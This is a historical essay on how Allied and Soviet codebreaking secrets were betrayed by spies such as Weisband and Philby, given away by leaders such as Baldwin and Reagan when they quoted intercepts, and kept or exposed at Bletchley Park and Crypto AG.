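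Cairncross's betrayal did not end Ultra, because the Soviet Union was fighting Germany and gained from every German message that the British could read. Telling the Germans would have hurt the Soviets at least as much as the British. The danger was that the Soviets would accidentally reveal the secret in a message sent in one of their own weak ciphers. The British had disguised their reports to prevent this, and Cairncross removed that protection without their knowledge.

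An ally can also lose its reason to keep a secret. After 1945 the Soviet Union was the main target of British and American codebreakers, so it had every reason to use what its agents had learned about their methods. Nobody outside the Russian archives knows how much Cairncross's reports influenced Soviet ciphers.

### Weisband at Arlington Hall

Weisband, a fluent Russian speaker, had worked for Soviet intelligence since about 1934. In 1941 and 1942 he collected aircraft secrets in Los Angeles from Jones York, who worked for an aircraft manufacturer. At their first meeting, Weisband identified himself with half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple that matched the half York had. The Army drafted Weisband in 1942 and sent him to its signals intelligence service in North Africa and Italy. He arrived at Arlington Hall in the autumn of 1944, and the KGB resumed contact with him early in 1945.

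Weisband was never a cryptanalyst, but his job was to help anyone who had trouble with Russian, so he had an excuse to go almost anywhere. He asked the secretary who typed the Russian section's reports to show him anything interesting. When a colleague briefed senior officials on which Soviet ciphers the section had broken and which it might break next, Weisband would come up afterwards and ask for more detail. On 20 December 1946, he stood behind Gardner and watched him fill in the names of the atomic scientists. Several books say it was Philby who watched Gardner, but Philby did not reach Washington until nearly three years later.

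According to a KGB report, which some writers date to 1948 and others to 1949, he had given the KGB many documents over one year about American work on Soviet ciphers. The documents showed that the Americans had learned where Soviet forces were stationed, how much various industries could produce, and something about Soviet atomic research. The report says that Soviet security agencies then took "defensive measures" that made American codebreaking much less effective.

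### The loss of Soviet traffic in 1948

The Americans and British had spent three years breaking into high-level Soviet military and civilian ciphers, but they lost that access during 1948. Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, a paper that two NSA officers presented in 2003, says that all five top-secret systems disappeared. The Americans could still listen to unenciphered Soviet messages. In December 1948 about 55 people at Arlington Hall were scanning that traffic, and Weisband was the deputy head of their unit.

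American intelligence officers later called the loss Black Friday, but accounts of it differ. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a long critique of the literature on Venona, describes a single coordinated change on Friday, 29 October 1948. Benson reports an agency legend that puts it on 20 December 1949, although that was a Tuesday. The 2003 paper says there was no such day and the systems disappeared over several months from the middle of 1948.

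Documents from the time mostly support the gradual version. A Soviet order of August 1948 called for sending enciphered messages by landline wherever possible. The US Navy had finished a study of the changes by 26 October, three days before the supposed Black Friday. But on 15 November the head of GCHQ wrote about a sudden disappearance of high-grade traffic. A large change at the end of October may therefore have removed what was left after a summer of smaller losses.

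It is also uncertain how much of this Weisband caused. The official inquiry in 1948 blamed nobody and concluded that Soviet communications staff had noticed that their own procedures were weak. The Navy's study found no clear evidence of a leak. Several senior officers still suspected a spy. Carter Clarke, who ran the Army's codebreaking agency in 1949 and 1950, told the FBI that the Soviets had changed their domestic systems every time his people broke one.

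The inquiry did not have the Soviet records, which are the best evidence against Weisband. In July 1948 he asked his KGB contact to have the ciphers changed more slowly, because the speed of the changes might expose him. He almost certainly believed, then, that his reports were causing the changes. The KGB report on the defensive measures also credits him, although an intelligence service has reason to exaggerate its agents' achievements.

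The 2003 paper adds that Weisband was the only known Soviet agent in American codebreaking at the time. This argument is weaker, because the same paper mentions another Army officer in the field, still unidentified, who apparently spied for the KGB until 1945. Phillips, who had worked alongside Weisband, reviewed the lost systems one by one for Benson's history. He had little doubt that Weisband played a part but could not attribute any single change to him with certainty. His judgment seems right. Weisband very probably hastened the loss, but some of the systems might have changed anyway.

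### Would the lost messages have warned of the Korean War?

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and Washington had no strategic warning. Gonzalez (2020) argues in *William Weisband* that American codebreakers would most likely have noticed the Soviet Union shipping large amounts of equipment to North Korea. American leaders might then have avoided the war.

The first part of this is plausible, because before 1948 the Americans had been following Soviet military logistics. But the lead would have had to last another two years. If Moscow had a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of replacing a given system each year for its own reasons, the Americans would have had only about an even chance of still reading it in June 1950. They would also have had to interpret the shipments correctly. Arms deliveries to an ally do not prove that it is about to attack, and American intelligence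 paid little attention to Korea before the war. Even a clear warning might not have persuaded North Korea to call off the invasion. So Weisband probably deprived the Americans of a chance of a warning, but the claim that he made the war possible goes too far.

The failure did change how the United States organised its codebreaking. A committee that examined it recommended a unified service, and the NSA began work in November 1952.

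### Philby and the warnings to Moscow

Philby arrived in Washington in October 1949 as the British secret service's liaison officer with the CIA and FBI, a job that entitled him to see Venona. He inherited his predecessor's files and from April 1950 received copies of the regular reports that the British representative at Arlington Hall sent home. He also attended a few meetings at Arlington Hall about Gardner's worksheets. Gardner remembered giving him progress reports and getting nothing in return.

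Weisband could report which ciphers the Americans were attacking, and Philby could report which spies they were about to find. Philby may have started doing so before he left London. Notes from a KGB file indicate that by late September 1949 he knew that British and American investigators had identified Fuchs. In October Moscow began advising American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to escape through Mexico. Morris and Lona Cohen, who had carried atomic secrets, got away. In May 1951 Philby had Maclean warned that investigators were closing in, and Maclean fled to the Soviet Union with Guy Burgess, another member of the group.

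But Moscow did not save Fuchs, Gold, Greenglass or Rosenberg. Its knowledge of Venona was itself a secret advantage, and the KGB, like a general with an Ultra decrypt, risked exposing its source by acting on what it knew. If every suspect had vanished just before his arrest, the Americans would have looked for a leak among the few people who knew the names. The escape of Burgess and Maclean drew this kind of suspicion to Philby. Burgess had been living in Philby's house in Washington, and London recalled Philby within weeks.

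Philby also had a personal reason to follow the work. Analysts were studying a small group of telegrams that Moscow had sent to London in September 1945, just after a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada. Some answered an urgent report from Philby about the defection. He could not destroy the telegrams and could only follow the analysts' progress from Washington.

### Messages that Moscow could not take back

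New ciphers could protect only Moscow's future messages. By 1947, when Weisband could have told Moscow that the Americans were reading KGB telegrams, Arlington Hall already had copies of nearly all the telegrams that would ever be readable.

The dates of the translations show that the work continued despite the 1948 loss. Benson counted 389 of Gardner's early translations in one folder, and only 22 carry markings from before July 1949. The other 367, or 94 per cent, date from after the loss. Some of these may be new versions of texts that Gardner had partly read earlier, so the share of new work done after the loss is probably lower. Analysts broke into the older codebook in 1953 and were still issuing first-time translations when the project was closing at the end of the 1970s.

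Venona helped to expose Weisband, who had betrayed it. In 1949 the FBI identified an agent in the telegrams as Amadeo Sabatini. Sabatini led the FBI to York, and in April 1950 York named Weisband. Weisband was probably also the agent called Zveno in a telegram of June 1943. Zveno had just taken an Italian course, apparently at Arlington, and was about to sail for Britain, which fits Weisband's army record almost exactly. Analysts did not issue a good translation of the telegram until 1979, twelve years after Weisband's death, and nobody connected it with him until the 1990s.

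Moscow was surprisingly slow to stop using the remaining duplicate pages. Its telegrams to the embassy in Canberra still used them in 1948. Coldspur blames Soviet incompetence. Other possible reasons are that fresh pads had to travel to Australia by courier, or that Moscow did not at first understand which pages were at fault.

A lead in reading past messages depends on which messages were intercepted and kept. The US Army had kept its copies, but in Britain hardly any KGB traffic between London and Moscow survived except some from September 1945. Benson could not establish whether the British had failed to intercept the rest or had thrown it away because they thought one-time pads made it worthless. Analysts read parts of about 25 telegrams from Moscow from that month. If the British had had several years of this traffic, Venona might have exposed Philby much sooner.

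### What vetting could have caught

Under its rules for this kind of work, the Army preferred people born in the United States and required a background check. Weisband arrived at Arlington Hall without the usual check, and Harold Hayes, a colonel who had commanded him in the Mediterranean, vouched for him instead. A check might have turned up his 1938 arrest in New York for harbouring an illegal immigrant, whom the FBI later believed to be a KGB officer. It might also have led to a former girlfriend who knew he did well-paid "secret work" delivering packages.

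In 1948 the FBI learned that Weisband had been in touch with a suspected Communist official in California, but Army intelligence did not hear of this until September 1949. By then two of his colleagues may have reported their own doubts about him, and his superiors restricted his access somewhat. Yet an Army background investigation early in 1950 found nothing against him. Two of the people interviewed were his friends, one of whom had been the best man at his wedding.

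After he was exposed, colleagues remembered that he wandered about, asked too many questions, gambled, gave generous parties and sometimes said "we" when he meant the Russians. These signs would have been poor evidence at the time, even though they look obvious in hindsight. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and that half of spies but only one in twenty honest employees behave like this. Someone who behaves like this would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being a spy, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

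Limiting access would have worked without anyone having to suspect Weisband, who could see work he didn't need to see in the open offices of Arlington Hall. The Russian section began to keep its projects separate around the end of 1948, partly because its managers feared a spy, but most of the damage had already happened. Separation also slowed the honest staff, and for a time Gardner had to withhold his results even from some of the people supporting him.

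It would not have stopped Philby, who saw Venona because his job required it. The Americans relied on British vetting, and the British trusted him as a senior colleague even though his first wife had been an Austrian communist. When two countries share a secret, each depends on the other's vetting, which it can't easily repeat.

### Why Weisband was never tried for espionage

The Armed Forces Security Agency, which had taken over the Army's codebreaking in 1949, suspended Weisband in May 1950. He denied everything. That summer he failed to return to a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage, and in November a court sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt, but he was never charged with spying.

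The agency did not want a trial. Oliver Kirby, who ran its work on Soviet ciphers, told Benson that he and his superiors believed Weisband had done very great damage, but were glad that he went to prison without talking. A trial would have required describing publicly what he had betrayed. The Soviet government already knew this, but other governments did not, and the American public had barely heard of the agency's work.

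The evidence was also thin. York, a confessed spy, could testify about aircraft documents in 1941 and 1942, but not about Arlington Hall. The KGB documents that describe Weisband's reports became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Prosecutors might have convicted Weisband of wartime espionage in California, but in 1950 they would have struggled to prove that he had given away any cipher.

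Secrecy weakened the investigation too. The FBI agents on the case did not know about Venona and never interviewed Gardner, Phillips or the secretary whose reports Weisband had asked to see. Lamphere, who worked with Gardner every week, did not learn that Weisband had been close to the project. The NSA's security office did not hear York's full story until 1960. As a result, the agency never got a reliable account of which systems Weisband had compromised, which it needed to judge what else Moscow might know.

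Benson thinks someone should have offered Weisband a chance to talk later in life, when he was selling insurance in the Virginia suburbs. In March 1966 the FBI told the NSA that it had no objection to an approach, but the NSA apparently never made one. Weisband died in May 1967. According to the 2003 paper, a KGB officer came to his house about a week later with a bag of cash to reward him for his services.

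## Political leaders who revealed intercepts

A minister can legally do as much damage to codebreaking in a speech as Weisband and Philby did by betraying it in secret. Ministers may reveal an intercepted message because it is often the best proof their government has of what another government is doing.

A minister who reveals an intercept gets public proof at once, but the codebreaking agency may lose intelligence for years. Suppose a lead yields one unit of value a year and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, and that a unit next year is worth 0.9 now. If a speech ends the lead, the agency loses 0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ and so on, which comes to about 4.3 units. A minister who counts only the next two years sees a loss of 0.81 + 0.81², or about 1.5 units, and may therefore reveal the source for about a third of the gain the agency would require. The agency is also a poor judge,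 because it benefits little from winning a public argument and so will nearly always want silence.

### Curzon's ultimatum, 1923

British codebreakers could read many Soviet diplomatic telegrams in the early 1920s. On 2 May 1923 the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, used some of them in an ultimatum accusing Soviet envoys of stirring up rebellion in Persia, Afghanistan and India. He threatened to end the two countries' trade agreement unless Moscow met his demands within ten days. Moscow had dismissed earlier British accusations as based on false information and spurious documents, but this time Curzon relied on its own messages.

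The British government's *Correspondence between His Majesty's Government and the Soviet Government* (1923) gives the date and sender of several intercepted Soviet telegrams. In one, dated 21 February, the envoy in Kabul planned to send 3,000 roubles and ten boxes of cartridges to Waziristan, on the Indian frontier. Curzon added that the Soviet foreign ministry would "no doubt recognise" the message. With those details, Moscow could find the original telegram and see which cipher its envoy had used.

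The Soviet government understood that Britain had deciphered its telegrams. In *Soviet Russia will not submit*, its foreign minister, Chicherin (1923), told a meeting on 12 May that Curzon had used distorted extracts from "obviously badly deciphered telegrams".

Yet the British kept reading Soviet traffic. Tiltman, in *Experiences 1920-1939*, recalls working on it in India, where he encountered a new type of Soviet cipher sometime in 1923. Soviet clerks took digits from a table of 1,000 five-digit groups, starting wherever they chose, and added them to their codebook numbers. Tiltman's section took months to recognise the system and solved much of it only in late 1924, some time after colleagues in London had solved a similar one. He doesn't connect the new cipher with Curzon, and the Soviets had already changed their ciphers several times since 1920.

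The system was weak because clerks reused the table. If 200 messages of 50 groups each are enciphered with the same 1,000 table groups, each table group is used in ten messages on average. Codebreakers can then compare those messages, much as the Venona analysts compared telegrams enciphered with duplicate pad pages.

### The ARCOS raid, 1927

On 12 May 1927 British police raided the London building that housed the Soviet trade delegation and ARCOS, a Soviet trading company. They were looking for secret documents that the government believed Soviet agents had stolen from the War Office. A catalogue entry for The National Archives' *Recovery of British official documents by raids on ARCOS Ltd, May 1927* identifies the item that prompted the raid as a manual used by the armed services.

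The police found a cipher clerk burning papers behind a door with no outside handle. They also found a list of secret addresses for contacting Communist parties abroad. But the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, admitted to the House of Commons on 24 May that they hadn't found the missing document. He couldn't report the arrest of any spies either, according to Hansard (1927), the record of parliamentary debates.

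Baldwin wanted to break off relations with the Soviet Union and needed a stronger case, so he read out intercepted Soviet telegrams. In one, from November 1926, the Soviet representative in Peking was told that Mikhail Borodin, an adviser to the Chinese nationalists, would take his orders directly from Moscow. The Soviet envoy in London had publicly denied that his government had any connection with Borodin. The telegram proved that he was lying, and probably no other evidence could have proved it as clearly.

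While reading another telegram, Baldwin paused to say that "there is one word missing". A stolen copy would probably have been complete, so the gap suggested that codebreakers had deciphered the telegram. A third telegram was less than six weeks old, which showed Moscow that the British were reading current traffic.

During the debate, David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, asked for the full documents, including their headings, so that members could see where they came from. The request was fair, but the headings would also help Moscow identify the ciphers. Baldwin agreed, and the published collection even included a telegram sent on 18 May, six days after the raid. The foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, refused on 26 May to publish further proofs and repeated the refusal four days later in an answer printed in Hansard (1927).

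Moscow moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads. McKay (1997), in *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941*, uses the codebreakers' archive to show what Britain lost. Its secret service had been getting copies of Soviet telegrams from post offices in Persia and Peking. Peking supplied so many that codebreakers could solve whole tables of added digits, and Baldwin read some of the results to the Commons. The telegrams were useless once the Soviets used pads. German codebreakers, who had also been reading Soviet diplomatic traffic, had no success with it after 1927. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), they still remembered the British disclosure with amazement in 1945.

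The first pads that Tiltman saw, in 1928, were not strictly one-time, because a clerk could use each page twice, reading each line in the opposite direction the second time. Tiltman's section could read little except a few messages with very predictable wording.

The speech may not have been the only reason the Soviets moved to one-time pads. Chinese police had raided the Soviet embassy in Peking that spring, and British police had entered a cipher clerk's room. Either raid might have led Moscow to replace its codebooks. But if the Soviets had feared only theft, new codebooks would have been enough. Their move to pads suggests they had concluded that the British could solve the old type of cipher.

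Britain still had some codebreaking success. From 1930, Tiltman could read radio messages of the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign Communist parties, though McKay couldn't establish for how long.

Baldwin gained little in return. His party had a large majority and would almost certainly have won the vote without the telegrams. Britain restored relations in 1929, but most Soviet diplomatic messages stayed unreadable for much longer.

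### Rowlands and the Falklands, 1982

On 3 April 1982, the day after Argentina invaded the Falklands, the Commons held an emergency debate. Ted Rowlands, a Labour MP and former Foreign Office minister, attacked the Conservative government for being taken by surprise. He told the House that Britain had been reading Argentine telegrams for many years, which made the government look careless.

Rowlands knew the secret from his time in office but was no longer responsible for protecting it. He didn't quote any messages or name a machine. His remark may still be why Argentina started changing its keys every hour, though the country kept buying from Crypto AG after the war.

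### The La Belle bombing, 1986

On 5 April 1986 a bomb in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed three people and injured more than 200. Nine days later American aircraft bombed Libya, and President Ronald Reagan explained why on television. He called the evidence "irrefutable" and said that on 25 March Tripoli had ordered an attack on Americans, and that Libya's mission in East Berlin had told Tripoli about the bombing a day ahead and reported its success afterwards.

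Reagan did not mention codebreaking, but few other sources could have revealed what an embassy reported to its capital on a particular day. The next morning the *Washington Post* reported that the Americans had intercepted and decoded Libyan cables. On 18 April Tripoli ordered its missions abroad to stop sending enciphered messages.

NSA leaders were furious about the leaks and considered asking the government to prosecute the press, although the president himself had described the messages. They also restricted reports on terrorism to paper copies for a fixed list of readers. The State Department complained that this was too slow, and the NSA had to relax the rule. The disclosure therefore delayed some warnings to American officials, regardless of how the Libyans responded.

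GCHQ and the BND had reason for alarm too, because both read other governments' messages from Crypto AG machines. Greg Miller reports that Iran, which knew that Libya was a customer too, became more worried about its own machines. (Jacobs, as noted earlier, doubts that the Libyan messages came from Crypto AG equipment, but other customers couldn't know that.)

The published histories don't describe a rush of customers leaving Crypto AG. Iran kept its machines, and the NSA was probably still reading most Iranian traffic in 1988. The company made no profit in 1987, but the spread of public cryptography was already hurting it, so Reagan's speech was at most part of the cause.

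### Disclosures in print

Writers often link Germany's adoption of Enigma to British accounts of First World War codebreaking published in 1923. In *The World Crisis*, Winston Churchill revealed that a codebook recovered from the German cruiser *Magdeburg* in 1914 had helped the British read naval signals for years. A cipher machine with changeable keys would be a sensible response to losing a codebook.

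The dates make the connection less certain. According to the NSA paper, the German navy began using commercial Enigmas around 1920, before Churchill's book, and ordered fifty of a newer model in 1925, after the book appeared. Churchill may have encouraged a navy that was already interested. He also made British codebreaking look less impressive than it was, since reading messages with a captured codebook takes much less skill than solving them.

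A later disclosure gave Germany much better evidence. Amos Peaslee, an American lawyer, was seeking compensation for wartime German sabotage. In 1925 Reginald Hall, the retired head of British naval intelligence, let him search more than 10,000 decrypts and copy 264. Accounts disagree about whether Hall had permission. Peaslee filed the copies with a claims commission in two parts, on 14 and 25 March 1927, which gave Germany access to them.

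The Germans suggested that the decrypts might be forgeries. Hall offered to produce the codebooks and have experts repeat the work, and the Germans then withdrew the objection. The NSA paper suggests that they may have wanted to find out whether the British had really broken the codes or had stolen the messages. That is a guess, but it shows how a target can learn more by denying what it has been shown, because a leader who responds with further proof reveals more about the source.

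On 28 March 1927 the German army met Enigma's manufacturer and agreed to develop the plugboard. The NSA paper attributes this decision to Peaslee's decrypts but acknowledges that the captured German documents never mention them. The manufacturer had also applied for a patent on a similar idea in August 1926. The decrypts therefore probably didn't inspire the plugboard, though they may have hurried its development.

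In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run an American codebreaking office until the government closed it in 1929, published *The American Black Chamber*. The book revealed that the Americans had read Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the naval talks of 1921 and 1922, and explained some of the methods. Japan's foreign ministry moved to cipher machines during the 1930s. The book probably made the ministry keener to change, but the Japanese navy had been developing such machines before the book came out. American codebreakers eventually solved the new machines too, so the book did more to slow them down and add to their work than to end their access permanently.

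### Why the results differed

| Disclosure | What the target learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Curzon, 1923 | Dated extracts from its telegrams | New ciphers, which the British solved |
| Baldwin, 1927 | Dated and recent telegrams | One-time pads |
| Peaslee, 1927 | Hundreds of old decrypts | Plugboard Enigma for the army, more pads for the Foreign Office |
| Yardley, 1931 | Old successes and some methods | New machines, which the Americans solved |
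| Rowlands, 1982 | A general claim | Hourly keys, then more Crypto AG machines |
| Reagan, 1986 | Dated summaries of messages | Libyan missions stopped using ciphers, but few customers left Crypto AG |

Technical ability explains some of these differences. Dover and Aldrich argue that many of Crypto AG's customers lacked the research capacity to recognise a weak machine. The German Foreign Office had capable cryptanalysts, and it had rejected Enigma in 1924 and 1926 because its chief cryptologist thought machines gave only temporary secrecy. But the Soviet Union had skilled codebreakers in 1923 and still adopted a cipher that the British could solve. Argentina's navy found a serious flaw in its Crypto AG machines in 1979 yet stayed with the firm.

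A target also needs a better system to switch to. The German Foreign Office sent relatively few secret messages, so it could use one-time pads for them. In October 1927 it paid 17,800 Reichsmarks for new pad-making equipment, compared with 5,000 for its first such machine two years earlier. An army with thousands of radio operators would have struggled to keep them supplied with fresh pads, so improving Enigma was more practical. Argentina couldn't replace its machines in the middle of a war, but it could change the keys more often.

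Crypto AG's customers had fewer alternatives than they might have expected. According to Dover and Aldrich, the firm had more than 80 per cent of the world market during the 1960s, and independent competitors were discouraged, bought out or shut down. This doesn't fully explain why customers stayed in the 1980s, because Gretag had been selling much stronger machines and a government could print one-time pads without a foreign supplier. Pads were slow and awkward, but a worried foreign ministry could have used them for its most important messages.

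The customers' behaviour makes more sense if they didn't believe their own machines were broken. Neither Rowlands nor Reagan said which cipher had failed. Argentina accepted the company's explanation that the British had listened to its weak voice scramblers. Other customers could imagine that Libya had made mistakes with its keys, or that the Americans had a spy. East German officials made a similar error before the bombing. On 26 March they met Libyan officials, and the next day the State Department warned their envoy about a planned attack. The East Germans concluded that an American agent had joined the plotters, but the Americans had been intercepting messages.

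Chicherin's speech shows that believing its ciphers have been broken is also not enough to make a government abandon that type of cipher. In 1923 Moscow knew that the British had deciphered particular telegrams, but it could treat this as the failure of particular ciphers. By 1927 the British had read the replacements too, which gave Moscow good reason to abandon the whole type. This best explains why Moscow reacted differently the second time, although Soviet cipher offices may also have become better at producing pads by then.

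Quoting intercepts with their dates is much more dangerous than making a general claim, because it lets the target identify the cipher and makes the leak hard to explain away. It does the most damage when the target has already tried a smaller fix and has a secure system ready.

### The case for disclosure

A democratic government can't keep every source secret if it wants public consent for using force. In 1986 Reagan bombed Libya over an attack in a third country. France refused to let the aircraft cross its territory, while Britain let them use its bases and had to defend that decision to its voters. If Reagan had offered no evidence, the American and British publics would have had to take his word that Libya was responsible.

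Reagan could have been vaguer, for example by leaving out the dates and the exchange between Tripoli and East Berlin. That might have protected the source a little, but would have made his claim much harder to distinguish from an ordinary accusation. Attacking Libya was also a more serious step than Baldwin's break with Moscow, so it justified a larger intelligence loss. Baldwin had the police findings and a safe majority, and could have shown the telegrams privately to opposition leaders.

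A government can instead publish a message and disguise how it got it. In 1917 the British gave the Americans the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of an alliance to Mexico. Hall tried to make it look as if American agents had obtained the plain text. Publication helped turn American opinion against Germany, but it also convinced German officials that their diplomatic ciphers were unsafe. By the peace conference in 1919 they were using ciphers the British couldn't read, but the war was over by then, so the British had already had most of the benefit.

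Disclosing intelligence to the public doesn't guarantee that a court will get the same evidence. In the 1990s German authorities arrested a man whom investigators suspected of organising the La Belle bombing, then released him because they were still waiting for evidence linking him to it. American officials told them that all the American information had come from technical intelligence, not from an informant. In 2001 a Berlin court convicted him and three others. It found that Libyan officials had helped plan the attack, but that nobody had proved Gaddafi's personal responsibility. It also criticised the American and German governments for sharing too little of their intelligence.

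## How long large groups kept the secrets

Baldwin and Reagan each disclosed intercepts in a single speech. By the end of the war, roughly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations, and hardly any of them spoke publicly about breaking Enigma for the next 29 years. Crypto AG's owners hid their role for even longer, although parts of that secret were published several times even though far fewer people knew it.

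### Who knew what

Most people at Bletchley Park knew only their own task. About a fifth of the staff ran or maintained the bombes, and they rarely saw a decrypted message. Radio operators at the intercept stations took down Morse without knowing whether anyone could read it. A bombe operator who talked during the war couldn't have told the Germans which networks the British were reading, but she might have given the secret away just by saying that the British had rooms full of machines for attacking ciphers.

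The figure of 10,000 is therefore too high as a count of people who understood Ultra. It also leaves out commanders, liaison officers and Americans who understood it but worked elsewhere.

Crypto AG had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, according to Miller. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) notes that most had no idea two intelligence agencies owned the firm. The chief executive and a few technical staff, such as Widman, knew. Crypto Museum reports that Bob Galvin, the head of Motorola, knew that the CIA and NSA were supplying designs but believed that Siemens owned Crypto AG. The agencies never formally told Sweden or Switzerland, though they assumed both had found out from people in the firm. The French had guessed, and about once a decade they asked the Germans to let them in on the secret.

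Nobody has published a count of the people who knew who owned Crypto AG. A few hundred over the years seems plausible, including officers at the CIA, NSA, BND and GCHQ.

### Why people kept quiet

Dividing up the work clearly helped keep the secret at Bletchley, where many veterans learned what their jobs had been for only when they read about Ultra in the 1970s. It worked much less well on Crypto AG's engineers, because an engineer who had to replace his strong cipher with a weaker one had good evidence that something was wrong, even if nobody had told him.

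The law also mattered, because Bletchley's staff signed the Official Secrets Act, which made disclosure a crime. Veterans began publishing memoirs within a few years after the government relaxed its ban in 1974, so the ban had probably been holding some of them back. Others stayed silent even then, and some never told their husbands or wives, which suggests that loyalty or habit mattered at least as much as fear of prosecution. The authorities still objected to technical detail, and Gordon Welchman lost his American security clearance after describing his methods in a 1982 book.

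Most of Bletchley's staff badly wanted Germany to lose, and many had relatives in the fighting. But people who share their employer's aim can still disagree about who else should know the secret. Cairncross also wanted Germany to lose, and he gave decrypts to Moscow.

People also had little to gain by talking. A former bombe operator in 1955 had no employer to embarrass and no journalist asking her questions. At Crypto AG, employees who exposed the firm would have lost good jobs. Miller writes that the owners paid well and offered perks, including the use of a small sailboat on Lake Zug. According to Miller, the CIA was furious when the chief executive fired Frutiger instead of keeping him quiet on the payroll. Sixteen years later the company made the same mistake by firing a salesman, Hans Bühler, and the two men then worked together against the company.

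### How Ultra became public

Marshall's letters, which Congress published in 1945, attracted little lasting attention because they were about Pearl Harbor and mentioned German ciphers only in passing. Books by Kozaczuk in 1967 and Bertrand in 1973 revealed much more, including that the Poles had solved Enigma first.

Winterbotham's 1974 book reached a far larger audience but gave a worse account of how the codebreaking began. He wrote that a Polish mechanic had worked in a German factory that made Enigma machines and had helped the Allies reconstruct one. He did not mention Rejewski's mathematics. Winterbotham had controlled the distribution of decrypts, so he knew a great deal about who received them but much less about how codebreakers produced them.

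The work on Lorenz stayed secret longer. In 1975 the British government released photographs of Colossus, and the following year the computer scientist Brian Randell gave a paper on it based on interviews with the people who had built it. For thirty years, histories of computing had described the American ENIAC, finished after Colossus, as the first large electronic computer. The government did not release the *General Report on Tunny*, which contained the full statistical method, until 2000.

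A government can reveal that it read a cipher and still hide how. Britain's reading of Enigma became widely known 29 years after the war, but its full method against Lorenz stayed secret for 55. One likely reason is that other countries kept using cipher machines after 1945, and publishing the British methods would have helped them find the machines' weaknesses.

### Early hints about Crypto AG

Ronald Clark's 1977 biography of William Friedman mentioned Friedman's secret trips to Europe in the 1950s but did not establish what he had arranged there. In 1982 *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's book on the NSA, drew on Friedman's papers at a library in Virginia and described a deal with Hagelin. The NSA promptly removed sensitive letters from the library, and the American Library Association took the agency to court.

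Hagelin was nearly ninety and in poor health, and the CIA feared that his papers would cause the same trouble. In February 1982, with his consent and his wife's help, it searched his study in Zug and took away anything that linked him to Friedman or American intelligence.

Bamford had found evidence of an arrangement from the 1950s, but his book did not show that the CIA and BND owned the company by then. A customer could believe the evidence and still think the arrangement had ended when Hagelin retired.

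### Hans Bühler and the German withdrawal

Bühler was one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen and knew nothing about its owners. He flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992 with a ticket home for the 20th, but the Iranians arrested him. They accused him of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol.

Miller treats the arrest as Iran finally acting on the doubts about its machines that Reagan's 1986 speech had raised. Crypto Museum points out that the charges never mentioned rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that Iran had wanted someone to trade for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar. The CIA's explanation fits the charges better, although Iran might have preferred not to say that it distrusted its own ciphers.

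Iran set bail at $1 million, which the company could not afford. The CIA agreed to pay half, but the White House refused the next day, so the BND secretly paid the full amount. Bühler got home in January 1993, deeply traumatised and convinced that the company had done too little for him. In March the company fired him, against the wishes of both agencies.

Bühler then contacted Frutiger, who had secretly filed a criminal complaint about rigged equipment. Swiss federal police questioned members of the board and had the machines examined but found no evidence. The company settled with Bühler for 250,000 francs. On 23 March 1994 he nevertheless appeared on Swiss and Austrian television and said that the BND, not Siemens, was behind the firm. The journalist Res Strehle published a book about the case around the same time. A court order eventually silenced Bühler.

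He was right about the BND, but it was already leaving the operation by then. On 30 May 1993 its president had told the CIA's director, James Woolsey, that Germany was finding the operation increasingly hard to support. The two agencies agreed on terms that December, and the BND broke off contact with the company. The CIA paid $12 million in advance and the rest when it received the shares in June 1994. The BND wanted to save money, avoid exposure and protect its European partners from American espionage. That last aim conflicted with co-owning a company that sold some of those partners weak machines.

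The people who left the operation when Germany withdrew still knew about it. Many BND officers thought Germany should have stayed, and some later helped write the German history that journalists obtained.

### From the Baltimore Sun to the Swiss inquiry

On 10 December 1995 Scott Shane and Tom Bowman published an article in the *Baltimore Sun*, the local paper of many NSA employees. They had the minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola and showed that one of the visiting "consultants", Nora Mackebee, had worked for the NSA. Crypto AG's chief executive, Michael Grupe, blamed disgruntled former employees and called the rest "pure invention". Crypto Museum repeats a rumour that junior NSA staff bought extra copies to read about things they weren't supposed to know.

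*Der Spiegel* ran a similar story in 1996. Two years later the journalist Wayne Madsen got most of the story right but wrongly claimed that the machines sent their keys along with the messages. A customer who tested a machine and found no keys in its messages might have felt reassured.

The full story came out in February 2020, when journalists reported the contents of the CIA and BND histories. Even then, many of the former officials and employees they interviewed insisted on anonymity, according to the Daily Herald reprint. The rigging of the machines had been reported in 1995, and Schneier (2020) pointed to that reporting in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* when he wrote that the story wasn't really news. But the CIA's ownership and the details of the operation were new to the public.

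The Swiss parliament's inquiry reported in November 2020. Its members first thought the Swiss records had been destroyed, but then found a large collection in a Cold War bunker. The documents showed that Swiss authorities had known about the operation since at least 1993 and had used intelligence from it. Meanwhile, the Swiss government had suspended the export licence of Crypto International, a new firm that had bought the old product line in 2018 and may not have known about the CIA's role. In July 2020 the firm announced it was laying off 83 of its 85 staff.

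### Published but ignored

A secret can be in print for years without its targets acting on it. The table shows when each of three secrets was first published and when an official body confirmed it or allowed people to discuss it.

| Secret | First detailed account | Official confirmation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied reading of Enigma | 1967 | 1974 | 7 |
| Friedman's deal with Hagelin | 1982 | 2014, when the NSA released censored papers | 32 |
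| BND ownership of Crypto AG | 1994 | 2020, by the Swiss parliament | 26 |

The gap mattered little for Ultra, since its target had surrendered. It was very valuable for Crypto AG, because the agencies kept reading customers' messages after newspapers had reported the main suspicion.

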